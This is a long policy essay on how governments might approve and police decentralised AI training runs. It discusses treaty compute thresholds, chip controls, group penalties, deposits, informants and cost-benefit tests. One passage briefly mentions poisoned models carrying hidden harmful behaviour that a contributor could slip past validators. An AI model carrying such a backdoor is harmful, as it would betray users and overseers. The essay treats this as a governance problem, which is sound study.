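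A provenance record lists where each dataset came from and who has changed it. The owner can also register a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one letter does. If a hospital registered the hash of its records before training, an auditor could recalculate it afterwards on the hospital's own computer and confirm that the records hadn't changed. This works now and reveals almost nothing about the patients, but it doesn't show whether the records were suitable or whether the hospital trained on them.

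Special hardware may eventually close the second gap. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can run a program and sign a statement about what it did. In principle, this could prove that a model was trained on the registered data, or that a forbidden dataset was not used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the versions on AI chips could not yet cover jobs running on several chips at once, which excludes nearly all large-scale training. A more realistic first use would be a hospital training a small module on a single chip.

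Someone has to look at the data to find out what it contains. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests a way for officials to inspect the data without collecting it. They would read it under supervision at the training site, which would log what they opened, and they could not take any storage devices away. A site that didn't give enough access could be refused permission to train.

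Sampling finds common problems well but often misses rare ones. If one record in 10,000 were harmful, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any. Reaching 95% would take about 30,000 records. Software could do much of the reading, but auditors would have to specify what it should look for. An open network whose organiser chooses the data from published sources is easier to check than a consortium of hospitals, because the regulator can inspect public data without visiting anyone.

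### Where no reliable check exists

No available tool can reliably find a training run on privately owned machines if its organisers don't advertise it and nobody involved reports it. Each site may be too small for a register and use too little electricity to stand out, and modern training methods greatly reduce the traffic between sites. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or that intelligence agencies could search for such runs, but he accepts that capable opponents might evade the internet providers' monitoring.

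There is also no reliable way to confirm the full contents of a private dataset, to show that a contributor has deleted its copy of a model, or to prove that nobody has trained that copy further. A regulator that made any of these a condition of approval would mostly be relying on promises. It might do better to ask for things it can check, such as a network design in which no contributor ever receives a full copy of the model.

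The political scientist Milton Mueller argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so controlling it as a general capability would mean controlling all such infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic. His argument is convincing for home computers and small servers, but much less so for frontier models while a few identifiable companies own most of the chips.

### The approval rule in MIRI's draft treaty

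Checks get harder when the contributors live in different countries, because an inspector from one country has no automatic right to enter a building in another. MIRI's draft treaty would create that right among its members. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Before a run that needed approval began, the member state would have to provide the code, the estimated compute and access to all the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the training facility and approve the run in writing. An international technical body could then ask for checkpoints and order a pause.

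Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, which both fall in this range, had no single training facility for inspectors to visit. The treaty deals with this by defining a chip cluster as any set of chips with either more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, including chips in different places that are networked "to perform workloads together". All such clusters would have to be in declared, monitored facilities. A network of strangers' machines would therefore count as one illegal cluster once it passed that size, even if every machine in it was far below the limit. Owners could keep their chips, but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. The treaty would also restrict research into decentralised training methods that could help people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

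This approach is consistent, but it mostly just prohibits decentralised training, and enforcing the prohibition would still require finding the machines. The draft estimates how long a government would take to register clusters of different sizes within its borders, and which methods would be most useful.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Very useful methods | Time until registered | Time to train to 10^24 operations |
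|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews | 1 day | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews | 10 days | 12 days |
| 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, black-market monitoring, sting operations, payment for handing over chips | 100 days | 117 days |
| 16 | Mandatory reporting, black-market monitoring, sting operations, payment for handing over chips | 2 years | 2 years |
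| 1 | None | Never | 32 years |

The last two columns rise together because the plan only has to find each cluster before it could complete a forbidden run. That reasoning holds only if each cluster works alone. With no waste, 100 hidden groups of 16 chips could in principle do together in about a week what one group would do in two years. They would waste a good deal, but even at a third of full efficiency they would need only about three weeks. The estimates are MIRI's judgements, and no government has tried anything similar.

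If one member suspected another of hiding a run, it could ask for a challenge inspection. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve the request unanimously, so either could block it. If the council approved, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. That might be enough to check on secret data centres, but it is fewer than the 70 or more contributors to Covenant-72B.

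The two governments could also get information from whistleblowers. The draft rates them as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory, but very useful for checking on another country. It would protect anyone with relevant information, including contractors and suppliers, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented them from speaking, and offer them and their families asylum.

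These rules would be a particular problem for the hospitals in the four-country consortium, because officials from the United States and China could ask to see patient records in a third country. Kryś and colleagues expect training that leaves data in its home country to make international cooperation easier. That would be more likely if a local regulator audited the records and sent only its findings abroad, although the other countries would then have to trust that regulator. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement, and it describes intermediate steps, beginning with voluntary disclosure.

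### An agency with chips behind it

Belfield's plan would require less of the states that join. Each country would regulate its own developers, eventually by requiring approval before very large training runs. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries were applying them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. The agency would also help members share the benefits of the technology.

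Countries would have a strong reason to take part, because members of a linked Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits nuclear exports to countries that don't accept the IAEA's safeguards. He wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers by not enforcing the rules. Stockpiled chips would help a haven only for a while, because newer chips would soon outperform them.

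An agency of this kind could simplify approval for the consortium. The foundation might send one set of documents to its home regulator, and the other three countries could accept the decision because the same standards applied everywhere. By 2024, government testing institutes in ten countries and the EU had agreed to form a network, and Belfield hopes that joint testing will gradually lead to shared rules. He doesn't expect this to be quick. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came 13 years after the agency began work.

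Belfield says his plan assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge, expensive concentrations of chips, and that there would be much less reason to adopt it if distributed training advanced significantly. The agreement he proposes would restrict chips like the B200s that Covenant-72B ran on. But most of the contributors' machines in Pluralis-8B had gaming cards, and Belfield wants to leave small-scale computing alone. Chip controls could therefore keep a haven from supplying much of a powerful open network, but they would do little about a network that ran on ordinary hardware.

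### States that do not join

MIRI's draft would normally refuse AI chips to countries outside the agreement, although they could still rent monitored ones in member states. Members could also impose sanctions, and might go further to disrupt a project they considered dangerous. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a few holdouts, but that enough untracked chips in such countries could make the whole system unworkable. Governments that expected a ban might also buy chips early, and some would refuse to let foreigners into military data centres, so other countries could not know whether those sites contained anything forbidden.

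China is the most important case. Belfield considers an agency of American allies without China more likely than one that includes it, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to the existing chip controls and fear of espionage. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so losing access to foreign ones would be less of a threat to it than to most countries. An agreement without China could cover most other contributors but would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. MIRI's draft requires China as a founding member, which makes it more complete but much harder to achieve.

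The United States already uses chip controls to extend its rules abroad. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. A data centre can also need a licence to start using chips it already has for such a customer. A bill that the House of Representatives has passed would let the department license remote access to controlled chips. These measures concern who uses the chips, not what they train, but a government could similarly attach a condition about unapproved training runs. Such measures work only when the data centre and its customer can be identified, so they would suit the consortium and the split run far better than a group of volunteers.

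The best evidence of which countries the volunteers are in may come from whoever runs the network. Pluralis, for instance, logged the internet addresses of those who asked to join. An address usually gives a rough idea of the country, though not a reliable one. A regulator with that list could see which foreign governments to contact, but if no organisation controls admission, there might be no such list.

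## What can penalties do when individual contributions cannot be observed?

A regulator may know everyone who took part in a training run and still not know who broke a condition. A hospital in a consortium may have trained on records it had agreed to leave out, or a volunteer may have continued after an order to pause. Economists have studied the same problem in workplaces and polluted rivers. Their solutions apply only partly to AI training, and better to small groups than to large ones.

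### What the models of approval assume

Economic models of approval usually assume that the regulator can see the evidence. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can pay for an experiment, submit the product or give up, and everyone sees whether each experiment succeeds. The regulator's estimate of quality is the share of trials that succeeded, with prior knowledge counted as earlier trials. If prior knowledge is worth 2 successes in 10 trials, one more success raises the estimate to 3 in 11, or 27%, and a regulator who required 24% would approve.

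Suppose the applicant can hide its tests. It runs three, two fail, and it reports only the success. The regulator still calculates 27%, although the full record is 3 in 13, or 23%. A coordinator who tests every checkpoint in private has many chances to do this. A regulator who suspected it would distrust good results, which would hurt honest applicants too.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) assumes that research results are public. The applicant pays for research and continues until the estimated chance that the product is good reaches an upper limit, where it applies for approval, or a lower one, where it gives up. A stricter standard makes it give up sooner, so a regulator who can commit to a standard in advance does best with a slightly more lenient one. The applicant always reports truthfully when it applies, and Henry and Ottaviani suggest as one reason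 that lying might carry an infinite penalty. On that explanation, the model relies on a perfect penalty already being in place.

Both models also assume that an applicant who withdraws or is refused gets nothing. This is roughly true for the maker of a drug that no insurer will pay for, but not for contributors who hold a complete model and can use it without anyone's approval.

Carpenter and Ezell think these simplifications describe drug regulation fairly well, although even drug companies leave many important trials unreported. For AI they describe worse cases, in which the regulator knows about a laboratory but sees only some of its tests, or never learns that the laboratory exists, and penalties have to compensate for what the regulator cannot see.

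### When a fine deters

Someone who weighs only the money will comply if:

c ≤ p × F

A penalty F can deter a party from breaking the rules if pF ≥ c, where c is the cost of complying, including any delay, and p is the chance that the regulator detects a breach and traces it to that party. If complying costs $10,000 and p is 20%, the fine has to be at least $50,000. Many people obey the law without doing this sum, so the formula is mainly a guide to how everyone else will behave.

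Anonymity lowers p, the chance of penalising a violator. Suppose a regulator has a 50% chance of noticing that someone in an open network broke the rules, and then a 10% chance of identifying them. The combined chance is 5%, so a $200,000 fine is needed for an expected penalty of $10,000. But if a court could seize only $20,000 from a volunteer, the expected penalty is $1,000, and raising the fine to $2 million would not increase it. Much the same is true of a foundation that spends all its money on a training run and then closes. Prison could deter people who have no money, but the authorities would still have to identify them.

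A developer who splits a run to avoid the rules can probably pay a fine, so deterrence depends on the chance of detection. If skipping approval saves $50 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the fine has to reach $500 million to offset the expected gain. That is not far below the roughly $620 million that the run's computing would cost at the prices used earlier.

### Why sharing one fine fails

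When nobody can tell who was at fault, a regulator might fine the whole group and let the members split the fine. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed why this kind of sharing goes wrong when a team is paid and nobody can see its members' individual efforts. The version here follows *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on the article.

Each of n members chooses an effort a_i, which costs that member v_i(a_i). Together they produce output worth x, and member i receives a share s_i(x). The best level of effort for the team as a whole is the point where a little more would add exactly as much output as it costs:

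∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

But each member counts only the change in their own pay, and so stops where:

s_i′(x) × ∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

The two conditions match only if s_i′(x) = 1, which means that every member's pay rises by a full dollar whenever output rises by a dollar. The members are dividing a fixed sum between them, though, so their shares of an extra dollar can add up to only one dollar in total. With two or more members, somebody always has a reason to slack. (This short argument covers only shares that change smoothly. Border gives a longer proof for the rest.)

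Penalties can deter slacking even when individual contributions cannot be observed, provided that money can leave the team. Each member receives a bonus b_i, larger than the cost of their effort, only if output reaches the best level. If one person slacks and output falls short, everyone loses their bonus, and someone outside the team has to keep the unpaid money. Holmstrom thought this gave firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships that divide all their income among the partners. In AI training, the outsider could be the regulator.

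### Charging everyone for the whole harm

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, which became a journal article in 1988, applied similar reasoning to farms whose fertiliser and soil wash into a river. The regulator can measure the pollution in the water, x, but not what came from each farm. It sets a target, x̄, and charges farm i:

T_i = t_i × (x − x̄) + k_i, if x is above x̄

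T_i = t_i × (x − x̄), if x is at or below x̄

The t_i term is a tax that grows with the excess pollution and becomes a payment to the farmer when the river is cleaner than the target. The k_i term is a fixed penalty for missing the target. The regulator can use either term or both. If each extra unit of pollution does the same harm, the regulator can set t_i equal to that harm. Every farmer then pays the full cost of their own runoff, even though all the others pay for it too.

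Holmstrom and Segerson were not writing about AI, so applying their schemes to a training run is an extrapolation. Suppose 50 contributors each have to spend $10,000 to comply with an approval's conditions, and each lapse causes $40,000 of expected harm, so compliance is worth the expense. One contributor lapses, and the regulator can see that someone lapsed but not who.

| Penalty for one lapse | What the lapse costs the party responsible | Total collected | Does it deter? |
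|---|---|---|---|
| Fine equal to the harm, split 50 ways | $800 | $40,000 | No |
| One contributor, picked at random, pays the harm | $800 on average | $40,000 | Only people who greatly fear a large loss |
| Every contributor pays the full harm | $40,000 | $2 million | Yes |

Under the equal split, a contributor saves $10,000 by lapsing and pays $800 for it, and the others face the same incentive. If all 50 lapse, the harm is $2 million and each pays $40,000, four times the cost of complying. Even then, a contributor that complied alone would reduce its own bill by only $800. An equal split works only in groups of four or fewer, where each member's share of the harm from one lapse is at least $10,000.

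Charging each of the 50 contributors for the full $40,000 of harm removes the incentive to lapse, because lapsing then costs a contributor more than it saves, whatever the others do. But the regulator collects 50 times the harm, almost all of it from people who did nothing wrong. A charge just above $10,000 each would be enough to deter lapses and would bring in about $500,000. To set it, the regulator would need to know what compliance costs, which contributors have reason to exaggerate.

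These figures also depend on the regulator noticing every lapse. If it notices only one in five, the expected charge falls from $40,000 to $8,000, and everyone lapses again. Restoring the full deterrent would require charging each contributor $200,000, or $10 million in total.

The harder part is deciding what to measure in place of pollution in the river. That pollution shows up within days, whereas a dangerous model might do no damage for years, or ever. A lapse that added a four-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion disaster would cause $40,000 of expected harm, but a regulator who waited for the disaster would almost never collect anything, and nobody could pay for the damage if it happened. The penalty would have to depend on a measurable breach, such as a run exceeding its compute limit or canary tokens from a forbidden dataset turning up in the finished model.

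### Fixed penalties and large groups

A regulator would probably find it simpler to charge everyone a fixed $40,000 if there is any lapse, because it wouldn't have to count the lapses. This penalty is Segerson's k_i term alone. It can work, but only if contributors trust one another to comply. A contributor who expects someone else to lapse expects to pay the $40,000 anyway, so they have no reason to spend $10,000 on complying. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which everyone complies and one in which nobody does.

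The trust required grows with the size of the group. Suppose each of the other members complies with probability q, independently. A contributor gains from complying only if:

$40,000 × q^(n − 1) ≥ $10,000

With 50 contributors, q has to be at least 97%, but 86% is enough with ten. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, similarly concluded that small workplace teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones if the employer sees only their joint output.

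The experimental evidence is moderately encouraging. *Collective versus Random Fining* (Alpizar Rodriguez, Requate and Schram, 2004) tested group fines and randomly assigned fines on Costa Rican students and managers of coffee mills, a source of water pollution. The two kinds of fine worked about equally well. Players usually reached the efficient result, but less often than theory predicts. *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson, 2022) reviewed the later research and found that proportional charges tend to do better than fixed ones. Letting people talk generally helps, though under some schemes they use this to collude. The players in these experiments were identifiable and couldn't leave, so the results are weak evidence about an open network.

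### Who would stay

Even careful contributors would have reason to fear a group penalty. Suppose each of the 50 has a 2% chance of lapsing by accident. Each can then expect to pay for 0.98 lapses by the other 49. At $40,000 per lapse, that comes to $39,200, nearly four times the cost of its own compliance. In a group of ten, the expected payment for others' lapses would be $7,200.

Segerson points out that a farmer could escape her tax only by giving up farming, and she thought even this might limit how high society could set it. A volunteer in an open network can escape a group penalty by unplugging a graphics card. People with savings, a known address and a habit of obeying the law are the most likely to leave, while those who are anonymous, penniless or out of the court's reach have less reason to. A group penalty could therefore shrink the network and raise the proportion of contributors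 who cannot be made to pay.

The consortium looks much better suited to a group penalty. Its ten or so members know each other, have assets, and joined for a benefit worth keeping. They can also reduce the risk, for example by writing audits into their contract. Kotchen and Segerson (2020), in *The Use of Group-Level Approaches to Environmental and Natural Resource Policy*, conclude that where a group has to coordinate, the success of group policies depends on whether the group has, or can create, its own means of enforcing that coordination. If the foundation's audits show which hospital lapsed, the contract can make that hospital pay the whole fine, so the group penalty can work without punishing the others for long. A contract that divided every fine equally would bring back the original problem, since each hospital would pay only about $4,000 of a $40,000 fine.

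Regulators can penalise a group without fining it. In some fisheries, they set one limit for a whole fleet and close the fishery for the rest of the season when the boats reach it. Hawaii's swordfish boats share a limit on the sea turtles they accidentally catch. Segerson's review cites a study of a North Pacific fishery in which dividing the limit among cooperatives gave owners a stronger incentive to manage their catch than one limit for the whole fleet. An AI regulator could similarly suspend a training run's approval when anyone breaches its conditions. No court would have to collect money, and everyone who wanted the model would bear the loss. The threat of suspension would have little force late in a run if contributors already held good copies of the model.

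A regulator could also hold the group charge in reserve as a threat. In Segerson and Wu's model (*Nonpoint Pollution Control*, 2003), farmers first get the chance to meet a pollution target voluntarily, and the regulator imposes a group tax only if they miss it. If the tax applies only to later pollution above the target, a single farmer does best to ignore the target for the first season, because he will owe nothing once he complies. Taxing from a lower level of pollution strengthens the threat, but in a group it also makes it easier for some farmers to rely on others' efforts. Applying the tax retroactively to the first season can remove both problems. A network that trains one model and disbands has no second season, so its tax would have to be retroactive, and most of the contributors may be impossible to find by the time it is charged.

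### Deposits

A deposit avoids the need to track down a contributor to collect a penalty, because the contributor hands over the money before the run starts and loses it for a breach. Some decentralised training networks already require participants to lock up tokens, which they forfeit if a checker finds that they faked their work. A regulator could make a similar deposit a condition of approval.

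Deposits make it possible to penalise contributors who are anonymous or can't pay, but they don't make violations easier to detect. The deposit must still be at least c / p, the cost of compliance divided by the chance of detection. With a compliance cost of $10,000 and a 20% chance of detection, that is $50,000, far too much for someone contributing a gaming card worth about $2,000. But a volunteer's duties could be much lighter than a hospital's. Suppose the only duty is to disconnect when the run's approval lapses, which means giving up $200 in payments. If the network's records identify half of those who stay on, a deposit of $400 is enough. Deposits therefore suit simple duties that software can check, but they can't stop someone who follows the rules on the network from training a private copy at home.

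The existing deposits also protect the network rather than the public. Participants want to punish faked work because it harms them, but they may want to train past a legal limit, and a network that controlled the deposits could return them. An independent trustee would therefore have to hold the deposits. They should be in ordinary currency, because a network's own token might lose most of its value on the day the regulator acted against the run. Even then, only organisers who applied for approval would ask for deposits.

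Better evidence about the joint result can reduce the need for collective punishment. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, shows that a team can usually have efficient incentives without throwing money away if its output has enough separate dimensions. The condition is:

(total number of choices the members make) / (n − 1) < m

where m is the number of dimensions. If each of 50 contributors makes one choice, 50/49 is just over 1, so two would be enough. This is a theoretical result, and a real regulator would face noisy measurements. But it suggests that a network's validators and public records may be worth more to a regulator than a larger fine, provided that different lapses leave different traces.

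### Paying informants

Rewards for informants raise p, the chance of detection. If a reward raised it from 20% to 50%, the fine needed to deter a violation that saves $10,000 would fall from $50,000 to $20,000. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million. A similar scheme could work well against a split run, where several engineers probably know the truth and the developer could afford a large fine.

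Rewarding informants with a share of a group penalty could encourage collusion. If the regulator collected $2 million for one lapse and paid 30% to whoever reported it, the informant would receive $600,000. A contributor could arrange for a friend to lapse, report it, and still be far ahead after both had paid the $40,000 charged to each member. Excusing the informant from the group charge would be safer. In this example, that would save a member who named the culprit $40,000, and the other innocent members could then be excused as well. Colleagues in a consortium might know whom to name, but strangers in an open network usually wouldn't.

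### The fines in current laws

Existing laws fine the developer, not the contributors. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million. At a 20% chance of detection, that would deter the company from a breach that saved it up to €60 million. On the same assumption, California's maximum would deter a breach that saved up to $200,000, which is less than the cost of an hour's computing in the $620 million split run. Such small fines may be adequate for a missing document, especially as bad publicity adds to the penalty, but they could not enforce a rule that made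 a company wait months for permission to train.

The consortium poses the opposite problem, because its foundation may have little money. If the foundation is the provider and has €2 million in the bank, the EU could fine it €15 million but collect only €2 million. California's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a foundation with little revenue would face none, however large its training run.

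The vetoed SB 1047 had a way of setting fines that fits shared training better. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, it would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat violations. For the earlier run with 60 contributors, which would cost about $156 million, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $15.6 million, however little its coordinator earned. To settle who would pay, a regulator could refuse to approve the run until the members had signed a contract making each of them liable for the full amount, or had put up the money.

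## Would the benefits of such a rule outweigh its costs?

An approval rule costs money and time, and the penalties behind it can hurt contributors who did nothing wrong. In return, it might prevent a disaster. A review is worth the wait if:

p × H > b × d

A review is worth the delay if pH > bd, where p is the chance that the review prevents a harm, H is the size of that harm, b is the benefit people lose for each day of waiting, and d is the number of days. Suppose a frontier model is worth $10 million a day to its users. A 30-day review then costs $300 million. If it might prevent a $100 billion catastrophe, it is worth the delay when p is above 0.3%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure p, but most arguments about approval rules are about the size of p, H, b or d.

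### The case for acting early

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall every copy or make sure that every copy gets a safety update. Legislators can relax a rule that proves too strict, so on this view waiting is a riskier mistake than adopting such a rule.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the harms of acting late often multiply, because a failure in one system spreads to connected systems, while the burdens of early precautions usually just add up. This applies better to models that companies have built into power grids and other critical systems than to a volunteer network's model that people run on their own machines.

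Governments may also have limited time to introduce the tools for enforcing a rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that they could lose their leverage over chip manufacturing as early as about 2032 or as late as 2036. If the earlier date is right, licences built into chips would arrive too late for governments to insist on them, because they would not be in wide use before 2032.

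Events in 2026 strengthened the case for rules that apply before release. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not yet released the models involved. But these were large, identifiable companies, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether a rule would work on a network of strangers.

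Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, formalise the argument with a model in which a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back down. The firm learns about the dangers by scaling up and by waiting. It may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to others or keep an outsized share of the gains. They prove that the best guarantee comes from a cap on each period's scale, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. The firm pays nothing below the cap and faces an infinite penalty above it.

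That result supports permission in stages more than a ban. Staged permission requires a regulator who can see how far the technology has scaled and stop anyone who goes too far. A regulator could probably do this with a single firm, but not with an open network whose contributors keep the weights.

Rules can also be hard to reverse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dean Ball said his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement that leads to the future everyone wanted to avoid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns against passing laws that depend on devices nobody has built, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility, and recommends funding the research first. These are good objections to a strict, permanent rule, but they are much weaker against a limit that the regulator must regularly review.

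### Marginal risk

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall. They want governments to judge it by its marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. If decentralised projects stay well behind the frontier and society can develop good enough defences, they think government intervention may be unnecessary.

Today's projects easily pass the first part of this test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the best downloadable models only six to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Covenant-72B roughly matches a downloadable model from 2023, so a criminal would have little reason to choose it over a much better free one. Suppose reviewing such a model had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the $100 billion catastrophe. The expected benefit would be $100,000,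 and a 30-day delay would cost more than that if the model was worth $4,000 a day to its users.

Whether the rule's benefits outweigh its costs depends heavily on what the regulator compares the model with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing it with both existing tools and closed models, and reserving the strictest review for releases that surpass the closed frontier. That seems too generous to a network whose model only equals the closed frontier, because a company can cut off a customer who misuses its closed model, but nobody can cut off someone running a downloaded copy. The best model that people can already download is therefore a better baseline.

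This baseline can change. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could matter more if the companies that now release their weights stop doing so. A network that was harmlessly behind one year might then produce the best downloadable model the next, even without improving any faster. A model can also become more dangerous after release, through fine-tuning or new ways around its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore proposes testing models again when predefined triggers occur. It also finds that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline.

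Even a small model could add a lot of risk if it were trained on unusual data. A network that trained one on restricted pathogen records might give it an ability that no downloadable model has, so a regulator shouldn't conclude from low compute alone that a model adds little risk.

### Is collective training safer?

Decentralised training also has benefits. Kryś and colleagues expect training on private data to produce models that are more personal and better suited to local conditions. The hospitals in the consortium could use their records for training without sending them abroad. Cheap, collectively owned models might also stop a few companies from gaining too much economic and political power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) makes the same case for networks of smaller contributors.

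But the argument about power conflicts with the argument from marginal risk. A network that stays three years behind the frontier adds little danger, but it also does little to challenge the leading companies. If it catches up, it becomes a competitor, but its supporters can no longer argue that it is harmless. The companies can also copy any training method that works, as Kryś and colleagues acknowledge. The benefit to hospitals doesn't conflict with the argument from marginal risk, because a model can be useful in medicine without being at the frontier.

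Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, the startup behind Pluralis-8B, argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that open, collective training would make frontier AI safer than it is now. In his proposal, contributors would receive shares in the model in proportion to the compute they supplied. The model would run only inside the network, and nobody could extract a working copy for less than it would cost to train a new one. He argues that small countries could become part-owners of a frontier model instead of customers for somebody else's, companies would have less reason to race each other, and everyone could see how the model had been trained.

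The claim about transparency is the weakest. Long says a public recipe would remove the risk of poisoned models, which have harmful behaviour hidden in them. The recipe would show what the organisers intended, but a contributor could still slip in something else that a validator might miss.

The claim about power depends on who joins. Meta planned to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, which Long puts at about 350 × 10^18 operations a second. That is about 290 times Long's figure for Folding@home's peak, 1.2 × 10^18, which is half of Epoch AI's figure. If Meta had joined a training network the size of Folding@home, it would have owned more than 99% of the model. Long expects payment to attract far more computing than volunteering did, and cites Bitcoin, whose miners used around 17 gigawatts in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for Meta's chips, though no training network has come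 close to Bitcoin's scale.

A model that nobody could extract would be an improvement, since people couldn't remove the safeguards on a private copy. But no frontier model has this design yet, and Long concedes that it would worsen the no-off problem. Contributors would lose income by switching off a valuable model, and new ones would have a reason to join. If the network checked work imperfectly, outsiders could wreck a dangerous run by joining it and submitting bad updates. Perfect checks would rule out that emergency measure, and Long thinks the only remaining option might be to physically disrupt the network's communications.

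### Governing computing in general

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) describes AI as the latest product of a global system of devices, networks, data and software, rather than a separate thing to govern. Mueller argues that controlling AI would therefore mean controlling chips, cloud companies, the internet and software together, which would seriously harm free expression and competition. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes an earlier passage arguing that rival governments wouldn't trust each other enough to comply with a worldwide pause, and that a pause that did work would likewise require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing everywhere. The article compares this with American efforts from the 1970s to keep strong encryption out of civilian hands.

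How far Mueller's argument applies to an approval rule depends mostly on the threshold. At 10^26 operations, a regulator can ignore almost everyone who owns a computer. At the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, it has to register clusters slightly larger than 16 H100s, and Mueller's description starts to look accurate. As algorithms improve, regulators will have to lower the threshold if they want to keep catching the same abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research finding that thresholds low enough to stop attacks using miniature models would seriously disrupt ordinary academic and business work. Mueller's argument is therefore a good reason not to keep lowering the threshold to catch every dangerous ability, but a weak reason to exempt the largest runs.

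### One regulator, many risks

Ball objects to licensing itself in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to handle, and that the agency would face pressure from the industry and its opponents and hold too much power over a fundamental technology. He wants disclosure of the most serious risks, federal testing for threats to national security, and private organisations that check companies' safety claims. He has since joined OpenAI, according to Page (2026) in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, so he now works for a company that licensing would cover.

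Legislators could answer the objection about scope by limiting the rule to a few dangers, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. They could also divide the work among several agencies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) favours several partly independent centres of control that watch one another, because frontier AI has no single centre. This would suit the consortium, where a health regulator could judge the patient data while another agency tested the model.

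Political pressure is harder to deal with, and events in the United States in 2026 support Ball. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both from all customers. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and warns that a president could use the same power to favour a rival company or a political party.

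These events also support the opposite conclusion. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that officials improvise when legislators fail to write rules. The Center for American Progress wants a law that would let the government restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they face government review. A written law wouldn't remove political pressure, but it would make arbitrary decisions easier for companies to challenge.

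Delay is the other main cost of licensing. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. According to the newsletter, delays to this family of drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. Officials get blamed for a harmful drug they approve but rarely for a useful one they hold back. This is a serious point about incentives, but it leaves out the harm that caution can prevent, as when the FDA kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market.

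Reviews of AI models might take weeks rather than years, but models go out of date quickly. In a passage reposted by Willison (2026), Ball argues that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day delay uses up 15% of it. A network that gives its model away would not lose sales, but its volunteers may leave while they wait.

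### Who would carry the burden

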